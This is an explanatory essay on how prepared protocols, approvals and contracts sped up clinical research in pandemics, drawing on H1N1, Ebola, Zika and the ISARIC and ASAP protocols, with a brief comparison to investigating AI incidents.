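# Protocols and data systems prepared before a crisis: what made pandemic research fast, and what AI safety would need

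## What a study needs before it can start, and why weeks matter

When a new infectious disease appears, doctors and health authorities need to know how dangerous it is, whom it threatens most and which treatments work. Clinical research can answer these questions, but a hospital study often takes months to set up, and an epidemic can pass through a city in less time. Research preparedness means doing as much of the setup as possible before the disease arrives, so that study plans are already approved, hospitals are already under contract, and researchers have databases of patient records they may lawfully use at short notice.

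The time a study takes to begin can range from about a week to many months. In February 2020 the University of Nebraska Medical Center received a group of people evacuated from a cruise ship in Japan, most of them infected with the new coronavirus. *Advanced Preparation Makes Research in Emergencies and Isolation Care Possible* (Brett-Major, Schnaubelt and colleagues, 2020) reports that the hospital enrolled seven of these patients in a study just over a week after conceiving it. *Compassionate drug (mis)use during pandemics* (Rojek, Martin and Horby, 2020) identifies 28 published studies from the 2009 influenza pandemic that followed hospital patients forward in time. The median delay before enrolling the first patient was 102 days. Two trials of treatments began after 244 and 275 days.

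The Nebraska figure starts from the idea for the study, while the 2009 figures start from the identification of the virus, so the 2009 figures include time before anyone had decided to do a study. From here on, set-up time means the time from the decision to do a study to the first participant or the first record analysed.

### What has to exist first

A study needs a question and a protocol, the written plan that sets out who can take part, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. It also needs approval from an ethics committee, whose job is to protect participants, and a drug trial usually needs the medicines regulator's approval as well. The researchers must have a legal basis for using patients' data, contracts between the institutions involved, and money. They also need forms for recording each case and obtaining consent, trained staff, and code for the analysis.

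Of these requirements, the research question depends most on the disease. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Muller, McGeer and colleagues tried to launch a trial of ribavirin, an antiviral drug that doctors in Toronto were already giving to patients (*Clinical Trials and Novel Pathogens*, 2004). Laboratory tests then showed no activity against the virus, reports of harm accumulated, and Canadian doctors abandoned the drug. The team also had to decide who counted as a SARS patient before a specific test existed. The World Health Organization's first definition (fever, respiratory symptoms and possible exposure) included many travellers with other infections. Enrolling such people exposes them to a drug that cannot help them and makes a useful drug look less effective than it is.

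Much of a protocol can nevertheless be written in advance. The International Severe Acute Respiratory and Emerging Infection Consortium (ISARIC), a research network, had worked for years on a Clinical Characterisation Protocol (CCP), a standard plan for collecting data and samples from patients with any severe emerging infection. Britain's version, CCP-UK, went into use early in 2020. The Nebraska staff edited ISARIC's protocol, case forms and consent documents instead of writing their own, which they estimate saved at least several days. They give as much credit to two things that documents can't supply: an ethics board that had practised rapid reviews, and staff who worked regularly in isolation units. This explanation is plausible, though it is one institution's account of its own success. In Toronto, one of the ribavirin trial's main investigators was hospitalised with SARS immediately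 after the trial received ethics approval, and several colleagues went into quarantine.

Researchers can prepare even a drug trial in advance if they design it for a type of illness rather than a particular germ. *Randomised trials during a public health crisis, such as pandemic flu* (Whitham, Brittain and colleagues, 2013) described a British plan to compare low-dose steroids with a placebo in adults admitted to hospital with influenza-like illness. The team meant to obtain the approvals and plan the drug's manufacture by the end of 2013, then leave the trial inactive, with a yearly review, until a pandemic was declared. A complete, approved plan that is kept inactive is a dormant protocol, and the event that starts it is the activation trigger.

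Contracts depend little on the disease, and they are often the slowest part. Sigfrid, Maskell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 76 articles on outbreak research in *Addressing challenges for clinical research responses to emerging epidemics and pandemics*. One article timed the start of a Canadian study of severe respiratory infections in the 2009 pandemic. Ethics committees took a median of 43 days after submission to approve the study, but a signed data-sharing agreement took a median of 276 days from when a hospital received the protocol. Insurance can take as long. *Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials* (Winters and Schilling, 2025) describes a trial whose organisers needed more than a year to settle an insurance policy in Nepal.

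Doubt about the law can block data sharing even where no law prohibits it. Bernier and Knoppers (2020), in *Pandemics, privacy, and public health research*, found that overlapping and contradictory duties left Canadian healthcare providers uncertain what they could share. A legislature can remove the doubt in advance with a legal gateway, a provision that permits the use of data for a purpose that would otherwise need consent or separate approval. Funders can also set money aside in advance. Sigfrid and colleagues note that without such a reserve, funding decisions have sometimes taken longer than the outbreak. Programmers can write analysis code early if they know the format of the records, and can test it on the records of patients with another disease.

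Many of the articles in that review recommended protocols approved in advance, but none had formally evaluated these or any other remedy in an emergency. So before COVID-19, the case for preparation rested largely on the recorded delays and the experience of people affected by them.

### Observational studies, randomised trials and statistical power

In an observational study, such as the Nebraska study, researchers record what happens to people without deciding what treatment they get. These studies can establish how an illness develops and which patients become severely ill, and they are more useful when they start early. They are less reliable for judging whether a treatment works, because doctors do not choose at random whom to treat.

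The difficulty is confounding, which occurs when a third factor is associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome. RCEMLearning, a teaching site for emergency doctors, gives the example of alcohol and lung cancer. Heavy drinkers get lung cancer more often, but they also tend to smoke, and smoking causes the cancer. Statisticians can adjust for a factor like smoking only if someone has recorded it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who receives the treatment, so the groups should be alike, on average, even in ways nobody has thought of.

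Early observational studies linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors tried against COVID-19, to lower mortality, as *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* (2025) recounts. Another observational study, *Hydroxychloroquine and tocilizumab therapy in COVID-19 patients*, followed 2,512 patients in a network of 13 hospitals and found practically no association. The death rate with the drug was 0.99 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22. Its discussion cautions that prescribing habits changed during the study and that adjustment may not have removed every bias. The large British randomised trial RECOVERY then found that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. Starting the observational studies sooner would not have removed the confounding. In *The Ethical Obligation for Research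 During Public Health Emergencies*, Barosa, Jamrozik and Prasad (2023) argue that authorities who adopt an unproven measure in an emergency have a duty to test it, by randomised trial where possible.

Randomisation does not help much if the trial is too small. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size, and it rises with the number of participants. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* (Yin, Zhang and Jin, 2020) examines a trial of the antiviral remdesivir at ten hospitals in Hubei, the Chinese province where the pandemic began. The investigators planned for 453 patients but enrolled only 236 between 6 February and 12 March 2020, after which the province had no more eligible patients. This reduced the trial's power from 80% to 58%, and it found no statistically significant benefit. A later trial with 1,059 patients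 found that remdesivir shortened the median time to recovery from 15 days to 11. *Advantages of visualisations to evaluate and communicate adverse event information* reports that the monitoring committee had a second reason for stopping the Hubei trial, which was that a higher share of patients stopped treatment because of adverse events on remdesivir (12%) than on placebo (5%).

### An illustrative wave

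The following example is invented, but it shows how quickly a delay uses up a trial's patients. Suppose that cases follow a bell-shaped curve with its peak in week 8 and a standard deviation of 2.5 weeks. A study that starts in week *t* can still recruit from a share of all cases equal to

1 − Φ((*t* − 8)/2.5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, that is, the proportion of a bell curve lying below a given point.

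Suppose also that the wave brings 40,000 patients into the hospitals concerned and that one in ten joins the trial. This is roughly realistic. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, put RECOVERY's share at 10–15% of eligible patients, with individual hospitals ranging from 3% to 80%. The trial tests a drug that cuts mortality from 25% to 20%. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is about

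(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090,

or some 2,200 patients altogether.

| Trial starts in | Share of cases still to come | Patients it can enrol | Power if it enrols them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 94.5% | 3,780 | 96% |
| Week 6 | 78.8% | 3,150 | 92% |
| Week 8 | 50% | 2,000 | 76% |
| Week 10 | 21.2% | 850 | 42% |
| Week 12 | 5.5% | 220 | 14% |

Delaying the start of a trial from week 4 to week 6 does little damage, but delaying it from week 8 to week 10 turns a trial that is slightly too small into one that would miss a real benefit more than half the time. To enroll 2,200 patients, the trial has to start by about week 7.7, a little before the peak. Hospitals could make up for some of the lost time by enrolling a larger share of their patients. If they enrolled one in five, a trial starting in week 8 would reach 4,000 patients.

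In the real outbreak in Toronto, 249 people developed SARS between 13 March and 25 April 2003. Muller and colleagues decided on their trial on day 10 and had approval from a first ethics board on day 15 and from the national regulator on day 18. That was quick, but 60% of the patients had already fallen ill by then. If the team had had every approval on day 10, it would have missed only 25%. Speed alone would not have made the trial feasible, though. The investigators first considered testing for a fall in mortality from 4% to 3%. By the formula above, that takes about 5,300 patients per group, or some forty times as many people in all as fell ill in the outbreak. They chose instead a combined outcome of death, mechanical ventilation or severe lack of oxygen, which occurs more often and so needs fewer patients.

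Real epidemics are rarely so simple, and COVID-19 came back in further waves, which gave late trials another chance to recruit. Studies that use existing medical records are also less vulnerable to delay, because the records remain after a wave has passed. Starting late still harms people who had to make decisions without the answer, but it does not shrink the sample. But researchers cannot go back and collect blood samples or bedside measurements that nobody took at the time.

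### Approvals in sequence and in parallel

Set-up takes as long as all its steps combined if each reviewer waits for the one before, but only as long as the slowest step if they all start at once. Suppose that, in the same invented epidemic, the investigators decide on the trial in week 2, and that ethics review takes three weeks, regulatory review three and the contracts four. In sequence, these steps take ten weeks, so the trial starts in week 12 and can enrol 220 patients. If they run in parallel, they take four weeks, and the trial starts in week 6 and can enrol 3,150.

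A dormant protocol with everything in place could start in week 2. Because few people are ill that early, the trial would enrol its 2,200th patient only about 1.4 weeks earlier, in about week 8.4 instead of week 9.8. On these assumptions, most of the benefit for a trial comes from avoiding a very late start.

Reviews often run one after another. According to *Conducting non-pandemic research during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kenya normally requires a trial to pass an ethics committee before the medicines regulator authorises it, but allowed the two reviews to run in parallel during the pandemic. In France, the investigators of a steroid trial in the 2009 pandemic concluded that they could have started a month earlier, before the peak, if approvals had run in parallel and local pharmacists had prepared the drugs. Sigfrid and colleagues, who report this, also cite an Ebola study in which a second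 ethics review improved the protocol and the protection of patients. Running reviews in parallel keeps both reviews, but requires some rework when one reviewer demands a change that the other must then see.

COPCOV, the trial that Winters and Schilling describe, shows the effect of slow approval on a larger scale. It tested whether chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine could prevent COVID-19, with a target that rose to 40,000 participants. The median wait for a first decision in each country was 104 days, and about half the countries reviewed the trial in sequence, which Winters and Schilling count among the largest causes of delay. Only Britain and Thailand approved it in time for the first waves, and it recruited fewer than 5,000 people. COPCOV is not typical, because a paper in *The Lancet*, soon retracted, had linked hydroxychloroquine to heart damage and made regulators wary for long afterwards.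 REMAP-CAP, a less controversial international trial of treatments for patients in intensive care, offers a more telling comparison. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports that it passed British review as fast as RECOVERY, which waited seven days for approval of its final protocol and enrolled its first patient two days later. Across European Union countries, REMAP-CAP needed about three months on average.

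### The same question for AI

AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, faces a similar problem when outsiders want to find out why something went wrong, as they did after an incident in July 2026. They too need a question, a method, legal permission, an agreement with the company and people who know the systems. They can arrange these before an incident or negotiate them afterwards.

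A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether its developer has released it or uses it only internally. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A transcript is the stored record of one agent's run, including its actions and its written reasoning if the company keeps it. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training that researchers can return to later. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

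AI incidents are only partly like epidemics. Epidemic researchers have to enroll patients before a wave ends, while an incident investigator faces the risk that the company will delete transcripts or change the system before anyone has examined it. But an investigator who has the original model and a copy of its working environment can run the same task hundreds of times, changing one condition each time, which no doctor can do with a patient.

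## Studies that came after the peak: H1N1, Ebola and Zika, 2009–2016

Much of the experience behind the later push for preparation came from the influenza pandemic of 2009, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016, and the spread of Zika through the Americas in 2015 and 2016. In each, important studies began only after cases had peaked. Missing protocols caused some of the delay, but researchers also had to wait for money, for drugs that nobody had yet made in quantity, and for agreement on what kind of trial was ethical.

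### H1N1 influenza

Laboratories identified the new H1N1 strain in April 2009. Doctors were soon giving corticosteroids, which suppress inflammation, to some of the sickest patients without knowing whether the drugs helped. French investigators started a trial in intensive care units to find out. As Annane, Antona and colleagues report in *Designing and conducting a randomized trial for pandemic critical illness* (2012), the regulator and the ethics committee approved it within four weeks, and the organisers prepared the drug and a placebo centrally and shipped them to hospitals within six. Recruitment opened on 9 November 2009, two to three weeks after the peak. The investigators counted 205 H1N1 patients on mechanical ventilation between August and the following March, and randomised 26 of them.

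This trial's investigators thought they could have started a month earlier with parallel approvals and local preparation of the drugs. They also had trouble recruiting because intensive care staff were overwhelmed with patients, and they recommended a dedicated research team in each hospital. Even if it had enrolled all 205 patients, the trial would have been small. If, say, 30% of such patients die without the drug, it would have had 80% power only if the drug cut mortality to about 14%, which is a very large effect. The investigators therefore needed more hospitals as well as an earlier start.

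The question stayed open for years. *Influenza virus-related critical illness*, a later review, found no completed randomised trial of corticosteroids in influenza. Observational studies pointed towards harm, but their results depended heavily on whether they adjusted for other differences between patients. *Glucocorticoid Treatment in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* describes a pooled analysis of 15 studies in which the odds of death were 2.3 times as high among patients who received the drugs. In the five studies that had made such adjustments, the figure was 1.31 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.80). Much of the apparent harm may have arisen because doctors gave the drugs to patients who were already more likely to die.

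In Britain the delay began a step earlier, with the decision to fund research. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), the main public funder of clinical research in England, gave researchers until 26 June 2009 to express interest in one of its pandemic calls. Britain's first wave peaked in July and its second in October. HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reported that NIHR had fast-tracked 14 projects costing £2.25 million, with results expected by the end of the year. The first collection of full reports, Health Technology Assessment's *H1N1 influenza and pandemic flu*, came out in July 2010, although government advisers may have seen some findings sooner.

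Simpson, Beever and colleagues (2019) concede in *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* that some of these studies finished too late to have an early effect on care. They contrast these studies with one funded in 2008, which published its results within weeks of Britain's first two cases, and attribute the difference to the time it takes to invite, assess and fund proposals and obtain approvals. Their explanation is reasonable, but a single early study is weak evidence for it.

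Some British teams moved fast without a dormant protocol. One was asked to set up a network of hospitals within four weeks and start reporting to government advisers within eight, and it met both deadlines, according to REF's *Responding to the threat of pandemic influenza*, a university's own account of its work for the national assessment of research. An ethics committee approved a study of pandemic vaccines in 18 days and later amendments within 48 hours. Sigfrid and colleagues cite a national trial that opened within 12 weeks thanks to emergency funding, faster approvals and redeployed staff. The vaccine research found that, in children under three, one of the two vaccines raised antibody levels more than ten times as high as the other, according to REF's *Preventing the Spread of H1N1*. But neither vaccine was available for large-scale use until the end of the second wave, de Whalley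 and Pollard write in *Pandemic influenza A (H1N1) 2009 vaccination in children*. By then manufacturing was the limit, so faster research could not have protected many more children from that wave.

The process was uneven even within Canada. *Acute kidney injury among critically ill patients with pandemic H1N1 influenza A* reports that a Toronto hospital's ethics board approved a study of H1N1 patients in intensive care on 30 April 2009. The study eventually covered 51 units. But in the timed Canadian study that Sigfrid and colleagues cite, hospitals took a median of 73 days after receiving the protocol to submit it to an ethics board, longer than the boards then took to decide. The whole start-up took a median of 335 days.

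One remedy is to have trials of seasonal influenza already under way when a pandemic arrives. Rojek and colleagues found 592 H1N1 patients in registered trials with public results, compared with nearly 34,000 courses of treatment described in the medical literature. They attribute 439 of the 592 to general influenza studies, but by the dates they list, only 109 of those patients had joined trials that began before the pandemic. Both of those trials enrolled their last patient in early 2010 and published in 2013. Preparing only for the start of enrolment does not shorten the time between the last enrolment and publication, which had a median of 444 days across all the published studies.

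### Ebola treatments and the dispute over randomisation

By June 2016 the West African Ebola epidemic had caused 28,616 confirmed, probable and suspected cases and 11,310 deaths. Weekly cases peaked in the autumn of 2014. A special ethics subcommittee at the World Health Organization took only six days on average to review an Ebola protocol. But the best-known treatment trial enrolled its first patient only in March 2015, after more than four-fifths of the cases had occurred.

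*A Randomized, Controlled Trial of ZMapp for Ebola Virus Infection* (PREVAIL II Writing Group, 2016) describes the PREVAIL II trial, which tested ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies. Every patient received the best supportive care available, such as fluids, and half, chosen at random, also received ZMapp. The investigators planned to enroll 100 patients in each group and checked the results repeatedly as they came in. They would declare ZMapp superior if the calculated probability that it reduced deaths within 28 days passed 97.5%.

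The investigators had enrolled only 72 patients when the epidemic ended. Among the 71 they could analyse, 13 of the 35 given supportive care alone died (37%), compared with 8 of the 36 who also received ZMapp (22%). The probability that ZMapp was better was 91.2%, encouraging but below the threshold. By the formula used earlier for the invented wave, a trial needs about 140 patients per group to detect a difference of this size with 80% power, so even the planned total of 200 might not have been enough.

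The dispute over whether to run such a trial at all dated from 2014. Adebamowo, Bah-Sow and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised controlled trials for Ebola*, argued that doctors should not randomise patients to conventional care when as many as 70% of those receiving it died and a new drug offered at least some hope. They also thought that withholding a drug by lottery would be hard to defend to frightened communities and could destroy what trust remained. They preferred designs in which everyone receives the drug and researchers compare survival with the rate expected without it, which would quickly reveal a drug that worked very well.

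Cox, Borio and Temple, three officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, replied in *Evaluating Ebola Therapies* (2014) that nobody knew whether the drugs would help or harm. They argued that mortality varied so much with place and quality of care that comparisons with past patients could easily mislead. They added that a randomised trial could still give every patient good supportive care, and could stop as soon as the answer was clear.

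The disagreement is largely about how well the drugs were likely to work. Researchers hardly need a control group if a drug cuts mortality from 70% to 10%, but they do need one if it saves one patient in ten. For example, *Evaluation of Convalescent Plasma for Ebola Virus Disease in Guinea* (van Griensven, Edwards and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that compared 84 patients given blood plasma from survivors with 418 earlier patients. Mortality was 31% with plasma and 38% without. After adjustment for age and the amount of virus in the blood, the difference shrank from 7 percentage points to 3, and the data were compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to some harm.

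The evidence favours the regulators' scientific argument, since none of the treatments tested in West Africa had a dramatic effect. The concern about trust was also real, but it applies more to how researchers explain a trial and what they offer the control group than to randomisation itself. For example, a later trial in Congo randomised patients among four treatments, so nobody received supportive care alone.

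### The ring vaccination trial in Guinea

Vaccine researchers found a design that answered part of the ethical objection and could cope with falling case numbers. Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017) report the results in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*. Whenever laboratory tests confirmed a new case, the team listed a "ring" of that person's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. The team randomly assigned each ring to be offered vaccination either at once or 21 days later. Everyone eligible would therefore be offered the vaccine, and the comparison used the three weeks between the two offer dates.

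The trial started in the spring of 2015, also well after the peak, but it could still succeed because it recruited people around known cases. Among some 3,100 eligible people in the delayed rings, 16 developed Ebola ten days or more after randomisation, or about 0.5% in a few weeks. In Guinea as a whole, about 0.03% of the population developed Ebola over the entire epidemic (around 3,800 cases among some 12 million people). A vaccine trial in Sierra Leone recruited about 8,000 health workers and recorded no Ebola cases among them, so it could show that the vaccine was reasonably safe but not that it worked.

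In Guinea, no one who received immediate vaccination developed Ebola from the tenth day onwards, and the investigators estimated the vaccine's efficacy at 100% (95% confidence interval 69% to 100%). After an interim analysis in July 2015, they stopped randomising and vaccinated every new ring immediately.

The headline figure may be biased because it compares people who took the vaccine in the immediate rings with everyone eligible in the delayed rings, and people who accept a vaccine may differ from those who refuse it. A US National Academies committee that reviewed the Ebola trials in 2017 noted that the unbiased comparison of whole groups had a confidence interval that included zero. It concluded that the vaccine most likely gave some protection, but that the amount was uncertain. The ring design let the trial produce a result despite its late start, but starting earlier would have yielded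 more cases and a more precise estimate.

### Virus persistence in survivors

The end of the wave affected an observational study in Sierra Leone much less, because its subjects had already recovered. Based on very little data, health authorities had advised survivors to abstain from sex or use condoms for three months after leaving hospital. Several clusters of new cases then seemed to have begun when a survivor infected a sexual partner. *Implementation of a study to examine the persistence of Ebola virus* (Deen, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) describes how the government, the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the study within five months of first discussing a protocol.

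The first phase enrolled 100 men and tested their semen every two weeks until two consecutive tests were negative for viral genetic material. A second phase added 120 men and 120 women and tested other body fluids. The organisers had to put up tents as clinics, hire about 20 people for each site and train them in infection control. They also employed survivors to explain the study to others, and credit this community work for much of the study's speed.

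Early results appeared in October 2015. The team found viral genetic material in all nine men tested two to three months after falling ill, in 26 of 40 tested at four to six months, and in 11 of 43 at seven to nine months. A positive test does not prove that a man can infect anyone, and the participants were volunteers, so the proportions may not hold for all survivors. But the findings showed that three months was too short, and they supported programmes to test survivors' semen. Researchers later used the study's materials to examine how long Zika virus persists.

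### Zika and pregnancy

In north-eastern Brazil, births of babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head, peaked in late 2015, some months after the Zika infections that caused them. De Araújo, Rodrigues and colleagues began a study in the city of Recife in January 2016 and published first results that September in *Association between Zika virus infection and microcephaly in Brazil*. They compared 32 newborns with microcephaly with 62 without it. Laboratory tests confirmed Zika infection in 13 of the newborns with microcephaly and in none of the others.

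A study that starts from the outcome and looks backwards can begin late and still give strong evidence of a link, but it cannot show how likely an infected woman's baby is to be harmed. To estimate that risk, researchers need to enrol women early in pregnancy, ideally before infection, and follow them until after birth. The largest such effort, the Zika in Infants and Pregnancy study, opened in June 2016, after the peak in the Americas, with plans to enrol up to 10,000 women. Its organisers wanted to know how the risk varied with the stage of pregnancy, whether infections without symptoms were as harmful, and whether an earlier dengue infection made a difference. These questions become harder to answer as fewer women catch the virus.

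This timing was typical. Bonet, Babinska and colleagues (2024), in *Maternal and perinatal health research during emerging and ongoing epidemic threats*, found that most research on mothers and newborns in the Zika outbreak took place after cases had peaked. They reviewed 94 research efforts relevant to pregnancy in epidemics and report that those with protocols, ethics approvals and data-sharing agreements already in place responded faster than those that needed new ones. They drew on publications and expert consultations and did not time each step, so their finding supports preparing in advance but does not show how much time it saves. Britain already had a system for studying rare conditions in pregnancy, and Simpson and colleagues note that researchers used it to study exposure to Zika.

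### How much delay did missing protocols cause?

None of these sources breaks down the delay by cause. A rough test is to ask what each study would still have lacked if its organisers had already had an approved protocol when they decided to act.

| Study | What a ready protocol could have saved | What would still have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| French corticosteroid trial | About a month, possibly more | Research staff in busy units, and more hospitals |
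| PREVAIL II | Time spent agreeing on and approving a design | ZMapp itself, which had run out by August 2014 |
| Guinea ring trial | Time spent devising the design | Safety tests in humans, which began only in October 2014 |
| Sierra Leone persistence study | Part of the five months | Clinics, trained staff and survivors' cooperation |
| Zika pregnancy study | Much of the paperwork | A blood test that reliably told past Zika from dengue |

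Administrative preparation would have helped most in the H1N1 pandemic, when hospitals, laboratories and existing drugs were already in place. It would have removed a smaller share of the delay in the Ebola epidemic. The vaccine used in Guinea had protected monkeys a decade earlier, but nobody had paid to test its safety in humans. This lack of funding was also a failure of preparation, and no study plan could have made up for it.

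In the articles that Sigfrid and colleagues reviewed, researchers in both rich and poor countries complained of slow funding and of multiple ethics committees and contracts. Those in poorer countries also lacked electricity, laboratories and staff. In Sierra Leone, the organisers of the vaccine trial had to renovate clinics, import freezers and install satellite internet before they could recruit participants. Politics could speed research up or stop it. The organisers of a Liberian vaccine trial credited its speed to decisive government action and a strong partnership with the United States. In 2015, Ghana's parliament suspended planned Ebola vaccine trials after rumours that they would bring the disease into the country.

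The published record probably makes paperwork look more important than it was, because the wait for ethics approval can be calculated from submission and approval dates, while no one records when a village stops trusting a research team. Also, 20 of the 76 articles in the review were editorials, comments or other opinion pieces. The measured delays, especially for contracts, are still long enough to matter, and they are among the easier ones to remove between epidemics.

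Researchers had made many of these recommendations after 2009. Sigfrid and colleagues found that governments and institutions did not adopt them globally, and that the same problems returned with Ebola five years later. They suggest that funding ran out as interest waned after each epidemic, and that no one was clearly accountable for acting because so many organisations were involved.

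## Protocols written and approved in advance, 2011–2019

After the 2009 influenza pandemic, researchers began to prepare studies for the next emergency. ISARIC, the network behind the CCP, started work in 2011, according to HDR UK's *Collecting COVID-19 data and samples in a way that enables global research*. In Britain, NIHR funded nine studies of pandemic influenza in 2012. The researchers then kept these studies on standby, as *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) explains. One of the nine was ASAP (Adjuvant Steroids in Adults with Pandemic influenza), the steroid trial that Whitham and colleagues had outlined.

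### The Clinical Characterisation Protocol

According to *The value of open source clinical science in pandemic response*, ISARIC launched the CCP with the World Health Organization in 2012, partly to avoid delays like those of 2009. The study is observational and, where possible, includes samples for studying the pathogen and the body's response to it.

The CCP defines patients largely by their illness, because no committee can approve a study of a named virus before anyone has discovered it. In the British version of August 2014, ISARIC (2014) listed the criteria for respiratory infections: a fever, at least one respiratory symptom, admission to a healthcare facility, and suspected or confirmed infection with a relevant pathogen. Separate criteria covered haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. In practice, an amendment narrowed enrolment to proven cases of two avian influenza strains, MERS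 (a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012) or a haemorrhagic fever, so a new virus would have required another amendment. In *ISARIC/WHO Clinical Characterisation Protocol for Severe Emerging Infections*, Baillie gives the international wording for 2020 in a single line: suspected or proven infection with the novel coronavirus as the main reason for admission.

Each hospital chooses a tier according to what it can manage during an outbreak. At tier 0, staff only fill in a standard case form. At tier 1 they also take one set of samples, ideally when the patient first arrives. At tier 2 they take samples every other day for two weeks, then weekly until the patient recovers or goes home, and again three and six months after enrolment. Tier 3 adds measurements of how patients' bodies absorb and clear drugs. Hospitals may move to a lower tier as cases multiply. This keeps the study going,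 but the most detailed samples then come from early patients in well-equipped hospitals, and these patients may not be typical. The protocol therefore calls for separate analyses according to which samples and data are available.

The British version also dealt with contracts, one of the slowest steps in setting up a study. It came with a standard agreement on the transfer of human samples, which hospitals accepted by approving the protocol, so hospitals and laboratories did not have to negotiate separate contracts.

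Anyone may copy and adapt the CCP for non-commercial use if they share their version on the same terms. ALERRT, an African research network, adapted it for African countries, and its *Clinical Characterization Protocol for COVID-19 disease* still has placeholders where investigators must insert their country's name. *Liver injury in hospitalized patients with COVID-19* records that the World Health Organization's ethics committee approved the CCP on 25 April 2013. That approval did not replace local review, so the CCP is only a template in a country where nobody has obtained approval. A research ethics committee in Oxford had approved the British version by August 2014, but the organisers were still seeking permission from individual hospitals. ISARIC's page for the protocol, *Clinical Characterisation Protocol (CCP) for Covid*, leaves ethics approval, funding and practical arrangements to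 the investigators.

Researchers used the CCP regularly rather than keeping it for one rare event. Before 2020, they started recruiting under it for MERS, H7N9 influenza, Ebola, monkeypox and tick-borne encephalitis. Researchers in Britain activated their version for the new coronavirus on 17 January 2020, according to *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug use and outcomes of COVID-19*.

### A steroid trial in hibernation

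A drug trial is harder to keep ready than an observational study because it needs a medicine, a placebo and a regulator's approval. Under the ASAP team's plan (Lim, 2015), patients with influenza-like illness would receive either 6 mg of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, or a placebo once a day for five days. Treatment would start within 24 hours of admission, without waiting for a laboratory test. The trial needed no extra examinations, and administrative staff could fill in the forms from routine records.

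The team expected hospitals to be too busy for the usual method of randomisation, in which a doctor telephones or logs on to a website to learn which treatment a patient should get. Instead, the manufacturer would pack identical bottles of drug and placebo in a random order, and the doctor would take the next pack from the carton.

The planners also did not know how severe the pandemic would be. In a severe one, the main outcome would be death or admission to intensive care within 30 days, and 1,100 patients in each group would give the trial more than 90% power to detect a fall from 35% to 28%. In a milder one, few patients would die, so the main outcome would be the time to discharge, which would need only about 920 patients in total. A steering committee would choose between the two outcomes before anyone analysed the trial's data, so investigators could not look at the results and then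 pick the outcome that favoured the drug.

Preparing before a pandemic gave the team time to settle a dispute over consent. The team consulted some 40 patients and members of the public, of whom most favoured spoken consent and only two preferred written consent. The ethics committee approved spoken consent on 29 October 2013 but reversed its decision two weeks later because the law on drug trials required a signature. It gave final approval, with written consent, on 19 February 2014. The disagreement lasted nearly four months, far longer than the six-week wave in which the team hoped to complete the trial.

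Other rules assumed that a trial would start soon after approval. NIHR normally expected hospitals to recruit a first patient within 70 days, and it had to exempt ASAP so that hospitals could give permission years ahead. The medicines regulator replaced the usual annual safety report with a yearly letter. Its approval was conditional on the team submitting an amendment at activation to confirm that the balance of risks and benefits had not changed, so one regulatory step would remain in the emergency.

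By late 2015 the trial had approvals for 40 hospitals. *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015) describes a plan to enrol the first patient within four weeks of activation and 2,200 patients within a first wave of about six weeks, an average of about nine per hospital per week. Every year the organisers checked that each hospital was still ready and interested, reviewed documents and contracts against current regulations, and replaced expiring stock.

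### The rehearsal of 2015

*Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team tested the plan at one hospital in Derby, with a junior doctor volunteering as the patient. The team activated the trial on 15 September 2015. The packs reached the hospital on day 28, and the volunteer enrolled on day 30, as scheduled. Once the volunteer arrived, staff took 23 minutes from the first alert to dispensing the treatment.

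Getting the packs to the hospital took most of the four weeks. The person qualified to release them was away, and nobody had arranged cover. When that person returned, they questioned whether the bottles protected the drug from light. The rehearsal also showed that the stock control system required pharmacists to take each pack out of its carton and log it, which could have disturbed the random order and threatened the trial's validity. The team changed the procedure so pharmacists could confirm delivery without opening the carton.

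The exercise cost £1,995, nine-tenths of it for staff time. It was good value because it exposed a threat to randomisation that the planners and reviewers had missed. It was less informative about speed, because a test with one volunteer at one hospital cannot reproduce a crowded ward, and the planners assumed that up to half the staff might be absent at some point in a pandemic.

### Fixed parts, blanks and expiry dates

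The two protocols differ in how much their designers could settle in advance.

| | CCP | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Aims, tiers, sampling schedule, core of the case forms | Drug, dose, placebo, method of randomisation, two possible main outcomes |
| Left blank | Pathogen, exact entry criteria, number of patients, each hospital's tier | Definition of influenza-like illness, choice of main outcome, which of the 40 hospitals would recruit |
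| Who activates it | Investigators in each country, once they have local approval | NIHR, after consulting health authorities and the trial's committees |
| What expires | Three-year recruitment term in the British version of 2014; the 2020 international version has no end date | Placebo stock, staff training, the regulator's view of risks and benefits; hibernation of up to ten years |

The fixed parts protect reliability, because investigators cannot adjust them to suit early results. The blanks make a protocol usable for an event its designers could not foresee, but someone has to fill them in under pressure, and reviewers may have to approve the changes.

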